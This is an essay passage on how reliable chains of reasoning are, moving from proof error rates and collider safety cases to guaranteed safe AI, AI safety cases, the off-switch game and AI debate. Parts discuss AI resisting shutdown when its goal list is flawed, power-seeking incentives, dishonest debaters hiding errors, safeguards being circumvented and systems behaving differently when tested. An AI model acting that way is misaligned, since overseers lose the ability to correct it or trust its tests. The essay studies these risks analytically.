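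"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating separately the chances that an argument's theory, model and calculation are good enough. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The model was wrong for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed either mistake. The calculation was wrong for the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

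### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would have noticed. In a 1999 paper, Arnon Dar and colleagues used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

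Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The flaw is evidence that experts can overlook a gap in an important safety argument. But the conclusion held up, as theorems often do when a proof fails, so the case is also some evidence that P(X | not A) is small.

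The worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008 that this would be harmless:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not evaporate, it probably could not lose its electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
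- If it could do without both, it would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability of disaster, though Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The overall probability can be that low only if the chance of disaster is also extremely small when the safety arguments are wrong. If the arguments have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 10⁻³⁶.

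Ord and colleagues calculate how unlikely a disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The end of the world would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster, P(X), could be at most 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument were only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without an argument. The limit of 1,000 deaths is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to estimate precisely the chance of disaster given a flaw. But Giddings and Mangano's later work partly supplies the argument Ord and colleagues ask for, because it covers what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. How much it adds depends on whether all three arguments could fail for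 the same reason.

### Multiplying along a chain

If a proof has n steps, each with an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that every step holds is (1 − e)ⁿ. With fifty steps and a 1% chance of error in each, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For the chance to reach 99%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 5,000 per step.

The 60% is the chance that the whole proof is correct. The theorem is more likely to be true than that, because it may be true even if the proof is wrong. If 60% of theorems with broken proofs of this kind are true, the chance that the theorem is true is 0.605 + 0.395 × 0.6, or about 84%.

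Errors often share a cause, as doubts about hazards in a safety case do. If each of a proof's fifty steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, and all that risk comes from one misunderstood definition, the chance of any error in the proof is 1%. At the other extreme, if no two errors could occur in the same proof, the chances would add up to 50%.

If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and the author corrects them properly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all fifty steps hold rises to about 90%. The chance is almost the same if the reviewer finds nothing to correct. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the errors the first one missed raises the chance to 98%, but one who misses exactly the same errors doesn't raise it at all.

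| Fifty steps, each with a 1% chance of error | Chance that every step holds |
|---|---|
| Errors never occur together | 50% |
| Errors are independent | 60% |
| About half of each step's risk comes from one shared cause | 77% |
| All the risk comes from one shared cause | 99% |
| Independent errors, one reviewer who catches 80% | 90% |
| Independent errors, two reviewers who each catch 80% independently | 98% |

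The 80% is invented, because nobody has measured what share of errors referees catch.

### When checks fail together

Shared causes of error make a chain more reliable than the product of its steps' reliabilities, but they make a set of separate proofs less reliable than if the proofs were independent. Suppose a theorem has two proofs, each with a 10% chance of being unsound. If the proofs are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. Suppose instead that 2 percentage points of each 10% come from the chance that a lemma used in both proofs is false. The chance that both are unsound then rises to about 2.7%, because a false lemma makes both fail. With a third proof that uses the same lemma, the chance that all three are unsound would be about 2.1%, and adding more such proofs could not bring the chance that all are unsound below 2%.

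Programmers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that three versions can vote, so a mistake in one does no harm if the other two are right. If each program failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together only about 0.03% of the time. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). According to teaching notes from the University of Washington, they found that programmers working separately often made similar errors, so extra versions may help somewhat, but one cannot multiply their failure rates together.

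In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) found that even a very small chance of a shared failure limits confidence. One of their examples is how cryptographers check whether a large number is prime, by repeating a test that can make mistakes. If each round wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, the chance of a mistake after 50 independent rounds is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But if there is a 2⁻²⁰ chance, about one in a million, that a computer fault makes every round pass, the chance of a mistake is about 2⁻²⁰. That is 2⁸⁰ times higher, which matches the largest underestimate they report.

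Too much agreement can reduce confidence. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each witness picks the suspect out of a line-up 80% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 10% of the time if not, but there is a 1% chance that the police have rigged the line-up so that everyone picks the suspect. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 98%. If twenty do, it falls to about 68%, because twenty witnesses at a fair line-up would rarely all pick the suspect, even a guilty one. Similarly, if twenty referees approved a long and difficult proof without asking any questions, an editor might wonder whether any of them had read it.

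### Splitting an argument into too many stages

Splitting an outcome into many stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look improbable. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. By Silver's estimates, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets were at 74%.

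Yudkowsky identifies three common mistakes. People forget that the probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, which may make success at that stage more likely. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so adding stages lowers the product.

All three can happen with proofs. If the first forty steps of a fifty-step proof turn out to be correct, the author is probably careful, so we should assume a lower error rate for the last ten steps than we did for the first ten. The theorem may also be true even if the proof is wrong, which P(X | not A) accounts for. And if someone rewrites a fifty-step proof as 500 smaller steps, the assumed error rate per step should fall from 1% to about 0.1%, which keeps the chance that the proof is correct at about 60%. Leaving the rate at 1% would cut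 that chance to under 1%, although the proof is the same.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid. One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time, and a single surprising election does not refute a 2% forecast. But it is safer to take a whole proof's error rate from the record of similar proofs than to build it up from guesses about each step. Ord and colleagues' 0.3% for the RHIC argument is such a guess, although they note that even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in one step would exceed the estimated risk.

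### Hume's endless doubt

If a person should doubt an argument because people make mistakes, perhaps they should also doubt their estimate of how often people make mistakes. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that this process has no end:

1. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people sometimes misapply them. Anyone who has finished a proof must therefore consider how often their reasoning has failed before, and be less than certain.
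2. Their judgement of their own reliability could also be mistaken, so they must allow for that too, which reduces their confidence further.
3. The same is true of that new judgement, and of every later one.
4. Nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so in the end no belief is left.

Hume's starting point fits the history of mathematics well. He observed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more still when their friends approve of it. Rechecking and approval would be unnecessary if a proof gave certainty at once. He did not expect anyone to accept the conclusion. He wrote that people can no more stop forming beliefs than stop breathing, and that doubts about doubts about doubts are too strained to influence anyone. He took this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

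That explains why people keep their beliefs but not where the argument goes wrong. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 that checking one's own reliability can turn out well, which should strengthen the original belief. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, find a mathematical mistake in the usual reading of Hume. On that reading, each new doubt multiplies confidence by a number below one. The correct rule, which Ord and colleagues use, also includes the chance that a belief is true when the judgement supporting it is wrong.

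For example, suppose a sum is 90% likely to be right if the judgement supporting it is correct and 50% likely if not, and that each judgement depends on a further one in the same way. Someone who doesn't doubt the first judgement is 90% confident in the sum. If they are only 90% confident in that judgement, their confidence in the sum falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 86%. Doubting the second judgement in the same way lowers it to 84.4%, and further doubts never take it below 83.3%. Multiplying by 0.9 each time would instead give 81%, then 73%, and approach zero. With other figures, confidence can rise.

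Millican objects in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that nobody has a duty to keep doubting in this way. Suppose you will lose $1,000 if you get a quadratic equation wrong, and someone offers to insure you. If you have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, the insurance is worth $50. You might recheck your records to confirm the 95%. But you almost certainly have no records of how well you assess your own assessments, so you would have no evidence for a further round of doubt.

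Millican's reply is more useful because it explains both why the first correction is reasonable and why one can stop correcting. Being unsure of an error rate also does not by itself require a further reduction in confidence. If the rate for some kind of proof is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, a given proof of that kind has a 1% chance of being wrong, just as if the rate were known to be 1%.

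### Can it be rational to doubt a theorem one has proved?

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, whatever the evidence. A correctly proved theorem of pure logic is a logical truth, so anyone who is only 99% sure of it breaks the rules of probability. Ord and colleagues' formula follows from the same rules, so strictly speaking it cannot assign such a theorem a probability of 99%.

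Christensen's *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007) argues that the doubt is still rational. Suppose you have checked a proof several times and are sure it is right. A trusted colleague then tells you that a friend named Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee, and you have just had coffee with him. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people, and the only symptom they notice is sweaty palms. Your palms are sweaty. You happen to be one of the 1% who are immune, and your proof is correct.

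Christensen argues that ignoring the drug would be irrational even for someone who had made no mistake, because the drug is such strong evidence of one. They cannot dismiss it on the grounds that their proof rules out a false conclusion, since everyone the drug has affected could say the same and feel just as sure. Ordinary fallibility is a much weaker reason for doubt, but it works in the same way, so anyone who has ever made a mistake in a chequebook has some reason not to risk their house to win a nickel by betting that a proof is correct.

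Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict: a person's beliefs should obey logic, fit the evidence about their own reliability, and take that reliability into account. Someone who is certain of a theorem ignores the possibility of error, while someone who is less than certain departs from logic. So anyone who might be mistaken falls short of some ideal, even if they have made no mistake.

The proof itself still matters. Christensen imagines two people, Cherry and Kelly, who reach the same conclusion with equal confidence and have equal reason to trust themselves. Cherry reasons flawlessly while Kelly blunders, and Cherry's belief is still more rational, so a person's track record cannot be all that matters. Some doubts also should not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contrasts a doctor who realises that she made a diagnosis after 36 hours without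 sleep, and ought to recheck it, with someone who hears from a smirking practical joker that they have taken a hallucinogen. It also describes cases where it is unclear whether to follow the original evidence or the doubt.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a published theorem can avoid the conflict with logic in practice by asking an empirical question: how often do statements with apparent proofs of this kind turn out to be true? Christensen doubts that this approach can be a complete theory of rational belief, because it treats Cherry's proof and Kelly's alike. But a reader who cannot tell which of them wrote a proof has to treat the two alike anyway.

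### Choosing a comparison class

To use the record of similar arguments, one has to decide which arguments are similar. Ord and colleagues used biomedical papers. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a mathematician told Sandberg, one of the three, that far fewer than 1% of mathematics papers were as badly flawed. The rate in Bergman's reviews, however, was one third. A narrower class may be more relevant but offers less evidence. The same essay quotes Ord's remark that physicists at Berkeley made two major thermonuclear calculations one summer and got one wrong. That is a 50% error rate, but two calculations are very little evidence.

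The choice of class can change the answer a great deal. If P(X | not A) is one in a thousand, the risk in Ord and colleagues' example is one in a million with a flaw rate of 0.1%, and about one in 3,000 with a flaw rate of one third. But the report's figure of one in a billion would require a flaw rate of around one in a million, and no plausible class has a rate that low. People who disagree about the class can therefore still agree that the report's figure is too low.

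The details of a case can justify a lower error rate than the average if they are more common among sound arguments than among flawed ones. Suppose that 10% of some kind of proof are unsound, and that 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones pass a test. Of a thousand proofs, 855 sound and 20 unsound ones pass, so about 2.3% of the proofs that pass are unsound. An author's confidence or the approval of specialists is much weaker evidence among accepted proofs, because the wrong ones, such as Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, had these too.

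Repeated tests against reality can justify assuming an error rate far below the average. Ord and colleagues give the example of lotteries, which depend on reliable probabilities below one in a million. A lottery company can trust its odds because it sells huge numbers of tickets and can compare the actual and expected numbers of winners. Nobody can test the probability of the end of the world this way, but the model used to estimate it sometimes also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, which people can count. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having one team argue that the risk is real while another assesses it neutrally. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no measurements. The similar mistakes that the programmers made while working separately are a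 reason to expect a smaller reduction.

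## How confident could a chain of reasoning make us that an AI system is safe?

A machine-checked proof could make us almost certain that an AI system is safe in a mathematical model. We would be much less certain that it is safe in the world, because the model, the definition of harm or the system may not match the proof's assumptions. Rough estimates of these doubts put the chance that such a guarantee holds between 12% and 87%, depending mostly on how open-ended the system's task is. The system may be safe even if the guarantee fails.

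### Guaranteed safe AI

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it and ask people to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

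- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The specification for a machine that makes DNA to order might require the machine to refuse any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier would then have to show, for each sequence, that the risk is below an agreed limit.

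All three parts are hard to build, as Dalrymple and colleagues admit. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" advice from a chatbot, and if developers use something easier to measure instead, a capable system may score well on the measure while doing harm. People are also too complicated for a model of them to be both accurate and easy to understand. One option is to include a range of possible human behaviour in the world model and prove that the system is safe for all of it.

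In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, so people could demand proofs even from an AI they do not understand. That is logically right, but people also need a program that checks the proofs correctly, and two checkers accepted Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

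Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed guaranteed safe AI with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme, which Dalrymple originally directed, set out to run advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. Its other aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

ARIA changed course in November 2025, moving the £18 million meant for training special AI models for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that there was little point in paying teams to train special ones. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has also cancelled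 a planned round of projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead. The programme ends in late 2027.

Funding is therefore now going mainly to proofs about software and hardware, some of which would protect against attacks by AI. This aim is more modest and has a better record. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) says only that such proofs eliminate whole classes of weakness, so defenders could concentrate on the rest. The more ambitious methods are still at the research stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as research areas and describes verified models of how AI affects its environment as "challenging to construct".

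### Safety cases for AI models

AI companies have shown more interest in safety cases, which do not need a proof. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent it, or that the system could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

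Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of possible ones. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work takes the term "safety case" from engineering but uses too little of the method. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one of many steps. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because nobody found it doing anything dangerous. One sketch lists evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

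Their criticism is fair, but engineering methods don't guarantee a good safety case either, as the Nimrod shows. Even *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which explains how AI developers could use safety cases, reports the criticism that they create false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case arguing that an AI model would not help cyberattackers. This part of the argument had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components. They also note that several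 different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence in it.

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the level of safety claimed for a system from how confident we should be in the argument for that claim. A developer might put the chance of serious harm at 1%, based on an argument that has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the chance of harm would be 20% when the argument is wrong, Ord and colleagues' formula gives an overall risk of about 2%.

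### What a proof leaves open

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that nobody can be certain that a formal specification includes everything people care about, or that a complex proof contains no mistake. One of his examples is a digital signature scheme from 2007 that came with a proof of security. Other researchers easily broke it two years later because the four-page proof contained an error. He expected specifications to be harder to write for AI than for encryption, because AI specifications involve philosophical questions about what is good for people.

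Muehlhauser still wanted proofs, because they justify more confidence than we would otherwise have. He summed up MIRI's view of advanced AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely would not. That last claim is too strong as a general rule, since most of the software people rely on has no proof. He applied it to AI because a system able to improve itself could affect the whole world.

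Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we cannot yet get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that it had no internal bugs of certain kinds, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software responsible for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would raise the success rate only from 50% to about 60%.

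Dickson's other objections are about building the model and matching it to a real machine. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. They would also need far more data about the body than anyone can collect. Even if a DNA machine came with a valid proof, a buyer could not easily check that it matched the machine in the proof and had no hidden defects or changes.

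Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even though nobody knows the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells and let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

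Ammann's example shows that a narrower question can make a proof more feasible but can also miss some dangers. Dickson had pointed out that someone could do harm by inserting DNA directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, and a test for viruses that enter cells on their own would not detect that. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. To check whether a machine matches its proof, Ammann suggests cryptographic identification, but this works only if the hardware is also trustworthy.

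Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Another commenter objected that without observations to guide the approximations, nobody could use the basic laws to work out in detail how water freezes. A third pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a program resists attacks than to prove that it won't harm anything else. A proof that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone's database would have to cover every database the program might contact.

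Some sceptics think no progress in modelling could be enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if people built a safe advanced system, they could not prove it was safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. Such limits generally arise because a program can be written to do harm only if a certain calculation finishes. A rulebook that correctly sorted all such programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can design systems they can prove safe. A gatekeeper can also reject any program it cannot verify, though it will then reject some safe ones.

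Since Dickson wrote, AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, as the 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Dickson had expected this, but argued that AI would help less with models and specifications. Ammann also warns in a 2026 plan that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand and check.

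### Formal arguments about how AI will behave

Researchers have also tried to derive general facts about AI behaviour from simple assumptions. Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and asked whether it applies to real systems.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to its action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges the action correctly, they will stop the robot whenever the action would be bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to interfere with the off switch.

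But the person may decide wrongly. If they do so with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting only if e is below 40%, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong about its action. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting. A robot that is too confident and knows the person is irrational has less reason to let them intervene, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use.

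Ryan Carey raised a more serious problem. The robot is uncertain only among the goals that its programmers thought of, and Carey gave examples in which a mistake in that list removes the robot's reason to obey. If every goal on the list favors an action, the robot will take an order to stop only as a sign that the person has made a mistake. Carey concluded that obedience should depend on one small verified part of the system, so that the robot would still obey if other parts contained mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the shutdown instruction as part of what the person wants. It requires that the robot's preferences about shutdown and about its other actions not affect each other. Programmers would still have to build a system with such preferences.

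Coherence arguments are meant to show that any capable agent will act as if it were maximising a single numerical score. Otherwise, the argument goes, others could exploit it. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and a difference of €10 would not change that. It might swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome minus €10, and end up worse off than it started.

Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the conclusion. The agent can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap without having to rank Rome against Oslo. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent can sometimes do better on average by committing itself in advance, which would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley's objection refutes the simple claim that any agent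 with gaps in its preferences must be exploitable, but it does not show that training will produce such agents.

Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many settings, most goals give an ideal agent a reason to keep its options open. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is better for 90% of possible goals. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the work to agents that choose imperfectly. Turner later warned against using the theorems to predict how trained AI models will behave, because training does not pick a goal at random and then produce a perfect agent for it. The theorems remain true, but anyone who cites them as evidence about a real model has to show that its training roughly fits their assumptions.

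Debate is a proposed method for checking arguments too long for a person to check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018 having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If one makes a false argument, the other can point to a false step, and the judge has to examine only that step. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither side can find. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a correct argument.

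Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules for debate in 2023 and again in 2025. In the 2025 version, one AI splits a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the honest side does not always have to find the exact mistake. The guarantee holds only if small changes in these estimates do not change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps would fail that condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all of them are right from 100% to 37%.

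### Multiplying five claims

Suppose a developer announces a proof that an AI system will not cause a certain kind of harm. The guarantee holds only if five claims are true:

- **Specification:** the formal definition captures the harm that people want to prevent.
- **World model:** the model correctly describes the part of the world it is meant to cover.
- **Proof:** the system really does meet the specification in the model.
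- **Deployment:** the system in use is the one in the proof.
- **Conditions:** while the system is running, the world stays within the proof's assumptions.

The table gives each claim an illustrative range. The low figures are for an AI agent with an open-ended task among people, and the high ones are for a narrow, well-understood job. Each figure is the chance that a claim is true if the claims above it are true, so the figures can be multiplied even though the claims are related.

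| Claim | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 60% | 78% | 95% | Middle from a measured error rate, the rest judgement |
| World model | 40% | 70% | 95% | Judgement |
| Proof, written | 85% | 91% | 97% | Estimated error rates for published results |
| Proof, machine-checked | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Judgement, based on the record of proof assistants |
| Deployment | 85% | 93% | 99% | Judgement |
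| Conditions | 60% | 80% | 98% | Judgement |
| **Guarantee holds, written proof** | **10%** | **37%** | **85%** | Product |
| **Guarantee holds, machine-checked proof** | **12%** | **41%** | **87%** | Product |

The 78% for the specification comes from the *Annals of Mathematics* study, in which experienced Lean users misstated 11 of 50 theorems and did not notice when they reviewed their work. That estimate may be too high, because harm is much harder to define than a theorem, or too low, because AI audits caught those 11 mistakes. A specification can also be exact and still leave out something that matters. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose recorded payments stay within budget, which does not establish that the seller charged no additional fees.

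The range for the written proof follows the estimate that between a few per cent and 15% of published main results are false or seriously defective, since only the truth of the result matters here. The figure for a machine-checked proof depends little on the proof's length. Yudkowsky argued in a 2005 message, which Muehlhauser quotes, that a verified proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided that the logical system is consistent. The same small program checks every step, so the steps are not separate chances to go wrong.

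Nobody has measured the other three. The flaw in Wi-Fi security, the bugs in verified software and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 are examples of models and assumptions that failed, but don't give a failure rate. Good predictions would not settle whether the world model is right either. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that accuracy alone does not make such a model safe to use, because errors can also enter through what the system observes, remembers or learns from feedback.

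Checking the proof by machine raises the middle figure only from 37% to 41%. After that, hardly any of the remaining doubt is about the proof. Making one claim certain and leaving the others at their middle values would have these effects:

| Claim made certain | Chance that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|
| World model | 58% |
| Specification | 52% |
| Conditions | 51% |
| Deployment | 44% |
| Machine-checked proof | 41% |

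The world model comes first because it has the lowest middle value. That value is a judgement, and someone who thinks harm is harder to define than the world is to model would put the specification first. The proof would still come last, because even in the most favourable column each of the other claims is at least ten times as likely to be false.

To be 99.9% sure that the guarantee holds, we would need about 99.98% confidence in each of the five claims. A machine-checked proof comes close to that standard. The *Annals* mistakes suggest that specifications fall far short of it, and we have no good track record for judging the other claims.

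### From a guarantee to a safe system

Here, a system is "safe" if it does not cause the harm in question. It may be safe even if the guarantee fails, just as a theorem may be true although its proof is wrong. The chance that the system is safe is therefore the chance that the guarantee holds, plus the chance that it fails but the system is safe anyway. If the guarantee has a 41% chance of holding, the chance of harm is at most 59%.

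| Chance that the guarantee holds | Safe if half of failures are harmless | Safe if 90% are harmless | Safe if 99% are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 56% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 41% | 70% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 87% | 94% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

In the last column, even the weakest guarantee gives over 99% confidence, but most of that confidence comes from believing that the system would be harmless anyway. That belief may be reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, and is much harder to justify for a capable system pursuing a goal, because such a system may find and use the situations that the specification left out.

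Other evidence can reduce the risk further if it does not fail for the same reasons. In the middle case, there is a 41% chance that the guarantee holds and a 10% chance of harm if it fails, which leaves a risk of about 6%. A separate safeguard that prevents 80% of that harm would lower the risk to about 1.2% if it works independently of the guarantee. But if half of the harmful cases come from a mistake in a world model that the safeguard also uses, the safeguard does nothing in those cases, and the risk is still about 3.6%.

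Tests are most useful when they check the claim we doubt most. If trials have an 80% chance of exposing a wrong world model and they find no error, our confidence in the model should rise from 70% to about 92%. That raises the chance that the guarantee holds from 41% to 53%, a bigger gain than we would get from checking the proof by machine. However, tests can't establish very low failure rates quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of doing the same. The test conditions also have to match real use, and an AI system that can recognise a test might behave differently during one.

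A safety margin can make a guarantee less sensitive to errors in the model. If a machine fails at 80 degrees and the proof shows that it stays below 50, the model can underestimate the temperature by almost 30 degrees without the machine failing. But a margin on temperature doesn't protect against a danger that nobody measured.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest short deployments. If the chance that a world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, independently of the other steps, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Splitting 1,000 steps into a hundred short deployments leaves the bound at 37% unless someone corrects errors in the model between deployments.

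A monitor can check for such errors while the system is running and hand over to a simpler backup when the world stops matching the model. The backup matters because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply stop. In one design that Ammann describes, engineers prove only that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That is a good objection to the word "guarantee" but not to the monitor, which is worth having even if the proof's assumptions have only a 13% chance of failing.

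### Arguments that AI will cause catastrophe

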